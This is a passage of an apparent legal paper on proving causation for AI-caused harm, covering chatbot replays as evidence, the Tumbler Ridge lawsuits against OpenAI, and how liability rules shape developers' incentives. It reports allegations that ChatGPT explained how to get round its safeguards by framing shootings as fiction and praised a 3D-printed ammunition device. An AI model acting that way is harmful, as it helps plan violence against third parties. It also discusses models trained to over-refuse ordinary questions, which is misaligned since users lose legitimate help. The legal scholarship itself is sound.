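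Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the interaction log as the main evidence when an AI agent causes harm, and would make detailed logging part of a developer's duty of care. A court would read the log to find the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Experts could begin a replay from that point, but the log cannot show what would have happened next if the developer had been careful.

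In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care, and draw a graph of how people and AI systems contributed to the harm. The graph could show where the missing safeguard belonged in the chain of events, and a replay could add the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the harm.

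### Would a judge admit a replay?

In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that offers an expert must convince the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the expert used reliable principles and methods; and
- the expert applied them reliably to the case.

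The 200 runs would probably meet these requirements if the experts restored the right model and loaded the whole conversation. Counting how often a machine fails is a familiar method with a known error rate. The obvious objection is that the conditions differed from the original ones, because American courts generally require an experiment that recreates an accident to take place under substantially similar conditions. OpenAI has written that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. That should not be enough to exclude a replay, because the conditions need only be substantially similar, but a replay that left out months of earlier conversation in a case like *Raine* should be excluded.

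The simulated attacker is easier to challenge. If nobody has checked the simulation against real users, a judge could reasonably find the method unreliable. The judge could still admit the replay's results up to the first changed answer and exclude the rest. The neighbour would then need other evidence, such as figures on how many users give up, to connect the refusal to the injury.

Rule 702 will not govern *Raine*, because that case is in a state court. California judges also exclude speculative expert opinions, and they admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientists generally accept it. The Raines' lawyers could argue that a replay only applies ordinary software testing to a new product. The argument is persuasive for the repeated runs but less so for a simulated teenager.

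Proposed Federal Rule 707 would make only a limited difference to AI evidence. It would apply the standards of Rule 702 to certain AI output that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to recommend action on it for now. The committee revised the draft and planned to consult technology experts, and Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee proceeds, the rule could not take effect until after May 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

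The draft covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a program's judgment that two works of art are similar. In a replay, the chatbot's answers are the behaviour under test, like the movements of a car in a crash test, rather than opinions about the case. The output of an AI system that grades the answers or plays the attacker is closer to expert opinion. But anyone offering a replay as evidence would almost certainly call an expert to explain it, and Rule 702 would then apply to the expert's use of those systems.

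The committee's draft note is still useful for anticipating what a judge might ask. Under it, courts would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to the system. Failure to explain how the system works would usually count against the evidence, but validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that.

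Access is the factor most likely to cause problems for a developer. Suppose the company runs its own replay, reports that the safeguard would have made no difference and refuses to let the neighbour's experts repeat it. The experts could not check which model the company used, how it wrote the simulated attacker's replies or whether it ran several versions and reported only the most favourable one. A judge should be reluctant to admit the result unless the neighbour's experts can run the replay too.

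## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: would a report to police have prevented the shooting?

OpenAI banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, but did not tell the police. The lawsuits over the shooting depend largely on the call OpenAI did not make. A replay can test what a chatbot would have answered, but not what police officers would have done if the company had called them.

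### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded another 25 people, according to *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (Bellisle, 2026).

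OpenAI has admitted the main facts about Van Rootselaar's accounts. The company's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that an automated system had detected her first account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no report because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public.

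The letter also says OpenAI had since made its criteria for telling the police more flexible, and that under the revised protocol it would report the account it had banned in June 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

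The claimants give a harsher account of the decision. British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a report to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Survivors allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). O'Leary's letter mentions neither a recommendation nor a refusal. No court has tested these allegations.

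The parties also disagree about ChatGPT's behaviour. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting the conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the chatbot refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times.

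### Where the lawsuits stand

Victims and their families are suing OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own lawsuit there on 21 September 2026, claiming that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". But a claimant must prove that the call would more likely than not have prevented it.

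In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' claims because a court in British Columbia would be better placed to hear them. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued the case concerns the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools, and that most of the witnesses and records are there. British Columbia's attorney general answered that OpenAI's decision not to report to police was made in the United States.

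The claimants also had to fight for the chat logs. OpenAI refused to give them to the province and is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations quoted in court papers secret. She allowed redactions only for weapons guidance and references to third parties, and ordered the claimants to file the papers publicly on 8 December. The parties still have to settle how much of the complete logs the public may see.

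The logs matter for causation as well as publicity because they should show what OpenAI's reviewers could read in June 2025, and therefore what OpenAI could have told the police.

On 7 December, a less redacted version of another OpenAI motion became public. The company had filed it some weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. In the motion, OpenAI argues that the law did not require it to tell the police, because it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

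That duty comes from *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI has a fair point that it was not treating Van Rootselaar and may not have known whom she would attack. The claimants can reply that a company whose staff review violent conversations and decide whether to call the police has already taken on part of the task of protecting potential victims. If the judge sides with OpenAI on this duty, the claim over its silence will fail without a ruling on causation.

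*Tarasoff* also shows that a report to police may not prevent the harm. The therapist had told the campus police about his patient. Officers detained the man, decided that he was rational and released him. About two months later, he killed the woman he had threatened.

No court has yet ruled on whether a report would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### Four links between a report and a different outcome

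For the claimants to succeed on causation, four things must be true of the imagined history in which OpenAI took care:

1. **Referral:** OpenAI tells the police about the account.
2. **Police response:** officers take the report seriously and investigate her.
3. **Effective intervention:** they take away the guns within her reach, or get her care that changes her plans.
4. **No substitute route:** she does not find other weapons and carry out the attack anyway.

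If the breach was the failure to report, the claimants don't need to prove that compliance would have led to a report, because complying would have meant reporting. For an earlier breach, such as setting the threshold too high or leaving mental health experts out of the review, they would have to show that better criteria would have led to a report. O'Leary wrote almost exactly that in the letter. Evidence that the reviewers had recommended a report would further strengthen the link between the earlier breach and the failure to report.

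The police response is harder to predict, but officers already knew the family. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the RCMP had visited the home several times over the years because of Van Rootselaar's mental health. Officers had apprehended her more than once for assessment, and sometimes she went to hospital. They had also seized guns from the house a couple of years before the attack. It seems likely that the RCMP would at least have visited her after a report from OpenAI.

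OpenAI's lawyers could reply that those visits had not solved the problem. A report might also have been slow to reach the local officers, since the company promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police only after the shooting. If OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan, the report might have sounded no more urgent than what the officers had already heard.

In the German ice-rink judgment, the town's inaction after two general warnings did not settle how it would have reacted to news of specific damage. In the same way, the RCMP's handling of mental health calls leaves open what it would have done with a transcript about shooting people. The RCMP said only that its last contact with the shooter was "sometime last year", according to CTV News. If officers saw her after June 2025, their notes would be among the best evidence of how they would have acted with more information.

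### Would the police have found the guns?

Canadian police can seize guns under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone's possession of them is dangerous. A judge then reviews the seizure and can prohibit the person from having guns for up to five years. A five-year order made in the summer of 2025 would still have been in force in February 2026, whereas a 30-day emergency order would have expired months earlier.

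However, the lawful owner of the guns seized earlier had successfully petitioned for their return. A defence lawyer told Global News that owners very rarely get guns back, particularly in cases involving young people, so that return may have been unusual. Still, a judge had already considered this household and allowed guns back into it.

Police have said little about the weapons. In February, B.C. RCMP (2026) said it had never seized the shotgun believed to have killed the victims at home or the main gun believed to have killed those at the school. The origin of the gun at the school was unknown.

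An FBI criminal complaint from October complicates this. It accuses James Bryant, a Washington State resident, of conspiring with Van Rootselaar, and includes chats in which she allegedly planned to use an SKS semi-automatic rifle that police had confiscated and returned (The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026)). According to the complaint, Bryant told officers that she had stolen guns and ammunition from her family's gun safe and hidden them in her room (The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026)).

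Both accounts could be true if she planned to use the SKS and then used another gun. The RCMP's statement came only days after the attack, so it could also have been mistaken. But the claim against OpenAI depends on where the guns were in the second half of 2025 and whether a search would have found them. Whether police had seized them before doesn't matter, because officers can seize a gun they have never seen. They could easily have found a rifle in the family safe, but not one that she bought secretly the following January.

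The answer may differ between victims, because she seems to have used different guns in the two places. If a search would have found the school gun but not the shotgun, a report might have saved the children but not her mother and stepbrother. A court would then have to decide causation separately for each group.

### Would she have found another way?

Bryant is accused of helping Van Rootselaar in ways that did not involve ChatGPT. According to Bellisle, the two were in contact for at least six months before the attack, and Bryant offered to livestream it, gave tactical advice and sent money for a lighter to use in an explosive device. The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted Bryant in October for conspiracy to murder in a foreign country. No court has convicted her.

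If these allegations are true, Van Rootselaar had an accomplice who might have helped her start again after a police visit. But the complaint also suggests that the plan was fragile, since Bryant sometimes tried to talk her out of it. The head of the FBI's Seattle office said nobody knows whether she would have gone ahead without Bryant's support. Six months before the attack was August 2025, so the conspiracy may not have begun when OpenAI banned the account in June. An intervention then might have been easier than one in January, although officers would also have found less evidence of a plot.

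OpenAI's evidence suggests that Van Rootselaar was willing to replace ChatGPT. After a series of cautious replies in the autumn of 2025, she wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model. OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90 percent. This weakens the claim that ChatGPT's answers caused the attack, because she seems to have relied on it less as the attack approached. It does little to weaken the claim that a report to police would have prevented the shooting, because switching to another chatbot would not have returned a confiscated rifle.

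The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked and that another refusal would have changed little. But if many of the refused prompts concerned violence, OpenAI also had repeated warnings about the person writing them.

### Invented numbers for the links

No one has measured how often a report like this prevents a shooting. The following probabilities are invented to show how the calculation works, and are not estimates of what would have happened at Tumbler Ridge. Suppose that the breach was the failure to report, so the referral counts as certain. After a report, there is an 80 percent chance that the police investigate properly. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that they remove the guns or get her effective care. If that succeeds, there is a 70 percent chance that she finds no other route. Then:

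P(shooting prevented) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

The table gives the result under each rule if a court applies that rule to OpenAI and the claimant or prosecutor has proved a duty and a breach.

| Rule | Result if a report had a 28% chance of preventing the shooting |
|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Claimants lose |
| Reversed burden, England or US | Claimants lose, because a report would probably have failed |
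| Reversed burden, Germany | Claimants win, because OpenAI cannot exclude a serious chance of success |
| Increased risk is enough | Claimants recover in full, or 28% if the court divides damages as in *Barker* |
| Loss of chance | Claimants recover 28% |
| Avoidability doctrine, prosecution of a manager | Not guilty |
| Risk-increase theory, prosecution of a manager | Guilty, if it is nearly certain that a report would have lowered the risk |

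The ordinary rule is harsher here than in the filter cases, where its errors can partly cancel out across separate injuries. Tumbler Ridge was a single attack, so all the claims will succeed or fail together unless the evidence about the guns distinguishes between the victims. A small change in the estimate could move OpenAI from paying nothing to paying everyone in full.

To see which link matters most, one can make each of them certain in turn and leave the others as they were.

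| Link | Invented probability | Chance of prevention if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Police response | 80% | 35% |
| Effective intervention | 50% | 56% |
| No substitute route | 70% | 40% |

Raising the probability of an effective intervention to about 90 percent would bring the claimants' overall probability above 50 percent, and no other link could do this alone. This result partly reflects the invented numbers, because the lowest probability in a product always has the most room to rise. But the real evidence also suggests that intervention is the weakest link. O'Leary's letter covers the referral, and the RCMP's record makes some response likely, but nobody has publicly explained where the guns came from.

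New evidence about the guns could therefore decide the case. Suppose investigators trace the school gun to the family safe and find that it was there throughout 2025. That might raise the chance of an effective intervention to 80 percent. The chance of no substitute route might also rise to 80 percent, because she would seem to have had no other supplier. The combined probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, and the claimants would narrowly win. The RCMP's investigation was still open in July 2026 (B.C. RCMP, *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation*, 2026).

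The claimants could also improve their odds by relying on the second account as well as the first. Suppose that a careful company would have detected her return and made a further report. If that report had a 35 percent chance of preventing the attack even after the first had failed, the combined chance is 1 − (0.72 × 0.65), or 53 percent. A court would have to accept that reasonable care required both steps and assume, as Lord Justice Hobhouse did in *Joyce*, that care would have been taken throughout. However, her falling use of ChatGPT would have left OpenAI less to notice.

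Better figures may also exist. OpenAI reports other users to the police, and the claimants could ask for records of what happened next. If the records showed that officers visited most of those users and took guns from many of them, the claimants could replace the invented numbers with real ones. A court would still have to ask how closely those users resembled Van Rootselaar.

### California law or British Columbia law?

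The dispute over where to hold the trial does not settle which law applies. A federal court in California uses that state's rules for choosing between legal systems, and those rules could lead it to apply British Columbia's law to a shooting there. A California jury might then have to decide causation under Canadian law.

California and Canada both start with the but-for test and the balance of probabilities, so a 28 percent chance of prevention is not enough in either. The known exceptions are unlikely to help the plaintiffs. California's relaxed test in *Rutherford* concerns asbestos, and the Canadian exception in *Clements* is for cases where nobody can tell which of several careless people caused the loss. Partial damages for the lost chance are also unlikely, because a California appeals court rejected them in *Dumas v Cooney* (1991), as did Canada's Supreme Court in *Laferrière*. Under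 *Allied Maples*, English law might require only a real chance that the police would have acted, but that case concerned financial loss.

California still offers the claimants some advantages when the evidence is close. They could argue under *Haft* that nobody knows what the police would have done because OpenAI made no report, and ask the court to make the company disprove causation. The analogy is imperfect because a lifeguard would have seen the drowning, while a report in June would not have recorded what happened the following February. A California jury may also be more willing to infer causation if it hears that executives overruled staff. In British Columbia, a judge could draw a similar inference from common sense under *Clements*, but would normally have to explain it in written reasons that OpenAI could challenge on appeal.

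The larger differences may lie outside causation. *Tarasoff* gives Californian claimants a precedent to build on, although OpenAI denies that it applies. In *Childs v Desormeaux* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court held that hosts of private parties generally owe no duty to people injured by a drunk guest on the way home, but it distinguished these hosts from businesses that profit from selling alcohol. OpenAI looks more like such a business, though a bar can recognise a drunk customer more easily than a chatbot company can tell whether a user is describing a fantasy or a plan.

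Proving causation could also be worth far more to the families under Californian law. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at $100,000 in 1978, adjusted for inflation, and parents in British Columbia who lose a child can generally recover only financial losses. California has no such general cap and compensates parents for the loss of a child's companionship.

### Can the claimants use the letter?

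The claimants will want to show the jury OpenAI's statement that it would now report the account. The company will probably object under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops claimants from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The California rule that could matter in *Raine* also applies to negligence, but not to product defects or the need for a warning. A judge may still admit the measure under Rule 407 for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

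The objection's main weakness is timing. Rule 407 covers only measures that a company takes after the harm. On 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago" and had changed the protocol over the past several months. If the company changed the criteria in, say, November 2025, Rule 407 would not exclude evidence of the change, even though it came after the decision not to report. OpenAI could answer that it made some of the relevant changes after the attack, which dated versions of the protocol should confirm or refute.

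The rule does protect the letter's promises of direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users, because those measures were still to come.

The claimants could also argue that the statement about the June account is the company's assessment of how its criteria apply to a past case, not a remedial measure. In *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the San Francisco court held that a report analysing a crash was not a remedial measure, unlike the changes that might follow from it. That precedent helps the claimants, but the letter mixes analysis and improvement more closely than an accident report does, so a judge might admit only some of its sentences.

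A court in British Columbia would not apply Rule 407. Canadian judges tend to ask whether evidence of a later precaution is relevant and whether its value outweighs the risk of unfairness, as Ontario's Court of Appeal did in *Sandhu v Wellington Place Apartments* (2008). OpenAI could therefore find it harder to exclude the letter in British Columbia, its preferred forum.

Even if a judge admits the whole letter, it will prove only part of the case. OpenAI can say that it learned from experience and that the old threshold was reasonable in June 2025. On causation, the letter supports the claimants on the referral but contains nothing about the police, the guns or Bryant. It may be more useful for arguing that, if OpenAI had better criteria months before the attack, it could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned. A report in the autumn would have come closer to the attack, when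 officers might have found both the weapons and the messages to Bryant.

### The Florida State University lawsuit

A lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 focuses more on what the chatbot said. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and she argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). For the claim about planning, the compliant alternative is a chatbot that refuses to help. Experts could replay the conversations to test whether a safeguard would have blocked the answers, but they would still have to show that the gunman would not have managed the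 attack without those answers. For the claim about the missing warning, a replay could at most show when OpenAI should have noticed the danger, and the court would again have to work out what the police would have done. The Tumbler Ridge victims also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, and Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter a central issue, whereas British Columbia's case focuses on OpenAI's failure to call the police.

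## What each rule makes developers do, and whether it is fair

A rule about causation also affects developers before anyone is hurt, because a company that knows the rule can work out what it would pay for leaving out a safeguard.

Suppose each injury in case A costs the victim $1 million, and running the filter costs the company $2 million per million uses. The filter is worth having because it prevents four injuries, or $4 million of harm. In case B, it prevents $7 million of harm for the same price. If reasonable care requires only the filter, a company that uses it spends $2 million and owes the remaining victims nothing. The table shows what a company without the filter would pay per million uses if every victim sued and proved the breach, with the injury figures as the only evidence of causation.

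| Case | Harm the filter would prevent | Balance of probabilities | Proportional damages | Full liability for increased risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million | $0 | $4 million | $10 million |
| B | $7 million | $10 million | $7 million | $10 million |

In case A, the company saves $2 million under the ordinary rule by leaving out the filter, and the public suffers $4 million of avoidable harm. Under either of the other rules, including the filter would be cheaper. In case B, including it is cheaper under all three rules, although the ordinary rule makes a careless company pay $3 million more than the harm it caused. A German civil court would probably reject the claims in case B too, so under German law the company could save money by leaving out a filter that prevents seven injuries in ten.

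These proportional damages follow the ratio method. If a court used subtraction and counted every use, the company in case A would pay only $40 in total, too little to persuade it to install even a very cheap filter.

### Wrongs that stay below the threshold

The economist Steven Shavell explains in general terms, in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985), that a fixed threshold can distort behaviour when a company's probability of having caused the harm is usually on the same side of it. If the probability is always 40 percent, the company never pays and has no financial reason to take care. Under proportional liability it pays 40 percent of every loss, so its payments add up to the harm it causes.

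*Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economic literature by Ben-Shahar (2000), reports that Levmore (1990), in *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs*, and the law professor Daniel Farber described the same gap as a problem of recurring misses. Recurrence matters because the ordinary rule's errors can cancel out if a company's cases fall evenly on both sides of 50 percent and the company cannot tell beforehand which cases will fall on which side.

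Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, finds it inconsistent that a court counts the four injuries the filter would prevent when deciding whether reasonable care required it, but disregards those injuries when applying the ordinary rule to damages. Porat would restore consistency with proportional damages, and accepts that estimating an exact probability in every case is expensive. A cheaper version would let courts award only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of damages. If courts rounded to the nearest step, the company would pay $5 million in case A and $7.5 million in case B, so it would still install the filter in both.

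A court could instead take away what the company saved, and then it would not have to ask which injuries the filter would have prevented. Levmore and Stuntz examine this remedy in *Remedies and Incentives in Private and Public Law*, drawing on Levmore's earlier article. In case A, the company would give up its $2 million, perhaps with a little more so that it ended up worse off. That could work for frequent injuries, because with ten expected per million uses there will almost always be a victim to sue. But if leaving out the safeguard had only a 1 percent chance of hurting anyone, the company would expect to give up just $20,000 of the $2 million. A court could multiply the payment by 100, but it would have to know the 1 percent figure, and a victim might receive far more than the injury cost. Levmore and Stuntz conclude that damages are generally the better remedy for accidents.

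### When does full liability deter too much?

Making a company pay $10 million for $4 million of avoidable harm need not make it too cautious, if courts set the standard of care correctly. The company can avoid the whole $10 million by spending $2 million on the filter, and it gains nothing by spending more. In Porat's example, which uses the figures of case B, a doctor faces liability of 10 for causing expected harm of 7. The doctor will still not spend more than 7 on precautions, because a court that sets the standard correctly will not require it. Tabbach, in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, reaches a similar result when people can also choose how much of a risky activity to do.

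On this assumption, too much liability does less damage than too little. The rule that seems unfair to careless developers would lead them to be careful, so hardly anyone would have to pay under it.

The result changes if courts make mistakes about breach. Suppose the filter in case A costs $5 million, more than it is worth, but a court might wrongly decide that care required it. Under full liability, the company would install the filter if it thought that mistake more likely than not, because its expected damages without the filter would be more than half of $10 million. Under proportional damages, it would never install the filter, because even a certain mistake would cost only $4 million. The ordinary rule is less likely to cause waste in case B, where a filter is wasteful only if it costs more than $7 million. A company would install an $8 million filter only if it put the chance of a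 mistake above 80 percent.

Mistakes are likely while the standard of care for AI remains unsettled, and they may deprive users of help as well as waste money. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that expects to pay whenever someone misuses the answer may train its model to refuse far more often than it should.

Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, showed how a proper causation requirement reduces this overcaution. Ben-Shahar retells his example of a stadium with a 9-foot fence that should be 10 feet high. The owner should pay only for injuries from balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, because higher balls would have cleared a proper fence. Many economists had assumed that the owner would pay for injuries from every ball that cleared the fence. On that assumption, an inch could decide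 whether the owner pays for all the injuries or none. An owner who is unsure what height a court will require then has good reason to build higher than necessary. If the owner pays only for injuries that a proper fence would have prevented, building an inch too low costs very little.

The fence example works because witnesses may have seen how high the ball was. When a developer leaves out a filter, often nobody can tell which injuries it would have prevented. Suppose ten balls clear the low fence and injure people, and a proper fence would have stopped two of them, but nobody knows which two. The owner pays for none under the ordinary rule and for all ten if increased risk is enough. Under proportional damages, the owner pays a fifth of each loss, which comes to the same total as paying for the right two.

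Proportional damages are therefore the safest choice if courts often demand too much care. But they can easily become too low to encourage care if victims often fail to sue or to prove a breach. If only half of the victims in case A sued and proved a breach, the company would expect to pay $2 million in proportional damages, no more than the filter costs. Full liability would still cost it $5 million. Which rule gives better incentives depends on which failure is more common, and courts have not yet decided enough cases against AI developers to tell.

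### Does it pay a developer to know?

All these calculations assume that someone has measured how well the filter works. That someone is usually the developer, who may prefer not to find out. Ramakrishnan points out that test results can give a claimant evidence of causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators often require them to test.

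Suppose a company thinks a filter is equally likely to prevent 40 or 70 percent of the injuries, and only the company can test which is true. If courts dismiss claims that lack figures, the company pays nothing as long as it doesn't test. Testing could only hurt the company, because it might then have to pay a $10 million judgment based on the results or spend $2 million on the filter.

Now suppose that courts presume causation and award full damages unless the company produces reliable figures. Staying ignorant without a filter would cost $10 million. The company's best choice then depends on what happens once the figures exist:

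| Rule once there are figures | Claims without figures fail | Courts presume causation without figures |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | No test and no filter | Tests, then installs the filter only if it prevents 70% |
| Proportional damages | No test and no filter | Installs the filter |

The top-right entry assumes that the test costs less than $1 million, because the test has an even chance of saving the company the $2 million cost of the filter. In that situation the company uses the test result to avoid a worthwhile precaution. So a presumption removes the reward for ignorance, but the company will install the filter in case A only if it also has to pay something when the figure is below 50 percent.

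The ordinary rule also gives a company a strong reason to influence a test result close to the threshold. Moving the result from 51 to 49 percent would save the company $10 million across the ten victims, compared with $200,000 under proportional damages. With proportional damages, courts would still have to check how the company ran the test, but they could worry less about small choices in its design.

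Levmore argues that demanding a high probability makes claimants work harder to find out what caused their injuries, because they would otherwise receive nothing. Claimants who can count on partial damages may not bother. Ben-Shahar replies that this depends on who can get the evidence more easily. Levmore's argument is a reason to be strict with a claimant who could have obtained a chat log and did not try, but not with one whose evidence is on the developer's computers.

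A proposal by Ariel Porat and Alex Stein follows from that reply. When the cause of a harm is uncertain, they would hold liable whoever created the uncertainty or could best have prevented it. A developer that kept the evidence would avoid this liability and face the ordinary rules instead. The EU's new product liability rules take a step in this direction by presuming a defect when a company disobeys an order to disclose evidence.

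A liability rule should cover decisions a company makes long before a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can log how people use the model, with one that publishes the weights for anyone to download. After a cyberattack, victims may be unable to prove that the attacker used the published model. The need to prove causation can therefore reward the riskier release. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because victims would still have to show which model was involved. Negligence law at least allows them to argue that publishing the weights was careless in itself.

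But a presumption should not apply to every missing record, because companies would then have reason to keep all private conversations indefinitely. A better presumption would cover only tests that a careful developer would have run and records it would have kept, such as the model version, the results of its safety tests and, for a fixed period, conversations that its own systems had flagged. A company that had kept these records would not lose just because the truth was still uncertain.

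Even then, liability may not give developers enough incentive to research better safeguards. A developer that invents a better filter bears the full cost, while its competitors can copy the idea. Ben-Shahar reports that some economists would therefore place full liability on the company best able to do the research, instead of dividing it by share of the harm. That would bring back the risk of overcaution, so public funding for shared tests seems a more direct remedy.

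### Harms too large to pay for

A developer that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. Without precautions, the chance of this disaster is 2 percent, and the company can choose among three safety programmes. The last column adds the cost of each programme to the company's expected loss of its own assets, assuming the company is liable whenever the disaster happens.

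| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for everyone else, since the last $150 million spent on it prevents $800 million of expected harm. The company chooses the basic one because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

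Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to do more, since a jury may excuse a company that took reasonable care. A company's lawyers can also tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from bankruptcy, which they could not say under strict liability. On these figures, however, the incentive is only strong enough to make the company adopt the advanced programme. If a jury would accept that programme as reasonable, the company spends $50 million and avoids the $60 million cost of the basic programme. If a jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid the same $60 million, so it is better off being careless. The comprehensive programme would become its cheapest choice only if it had about $30 billion to lose.

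For such disasters, it hardly matters whether courts award full or proportional damages. If the probability of causation is 40 percent, proportional damages for a $200 billion loss would be $80 billion, which would bankrupt the company, as would the full amount. Proportional damages would leave the company with something only if the probability were below 2.5 percent. Requiring proof on the balance of probabilities does matter, because at 40 percent the company would owe nothing.

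Economists have also proposed charging for risk, whether or not any harm follows. If the charge equalled the expected harm, this company would pay $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. It could afford either, and would choose the comprehensive programme. But someone would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and an error of a few tenths of a percentage point would change the bill by hundreds of millions of dollars.

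Regulation before release does not depend on the company being solvent after the harm. Ben-Shahar lists other arguments for it, including that many victims never sue and that a government may know more about a risk than the company does. The last argument applies poorly to AI, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. A regulator would not have to prove that a missing test had caused harm, so the gap in causation would not protect a developer as it does in court.

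### Must a company have caused the loss it pays for?

Taking money from one party and giving it to another needs more justification than good incentives. According to corrective justice theory, private law exists to repair wrongs between particular people, so those who wrongfully cause a loss must compensate the person who suffered it.

This theory is the best defence of the ordinary rule. In case A, the company probably did not cause the neighbour's injury, so it probably has nothing to repair. It did cause four of the ten injuries, but the neighbour is suing for only one of them. Porat suggests that this reasoning explains why courts so rarely award proportional damages, even though those damages would create better incentives. Full liability for increased risk is even harder to defend on this theory than proportional damages, because it makes the company pay for six injuries it did not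 cause.

Porat and Stein reply that proportional payments can satisfy corrective justice when the same wrong happens many times. Their example is DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage and that harmed the daughters of women who took it. Many manufacturers sold it, and decades later the daughters could not find out whose product their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the market. Each manufacturer then pays for roughly the harm it did, and the payments compensate every daughter for a wrong that one of the manufacturers did to her.

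A company that pays 40 percent in case A also pays for the harm it did. But six of the ten victims receive money even though the missing filter did not harm them, and the other four receive less than half of what the company owes them. The defence of *Sindell* therefore justifies taking $4 million from the company better than it justifies dividing that money equally among the ten.

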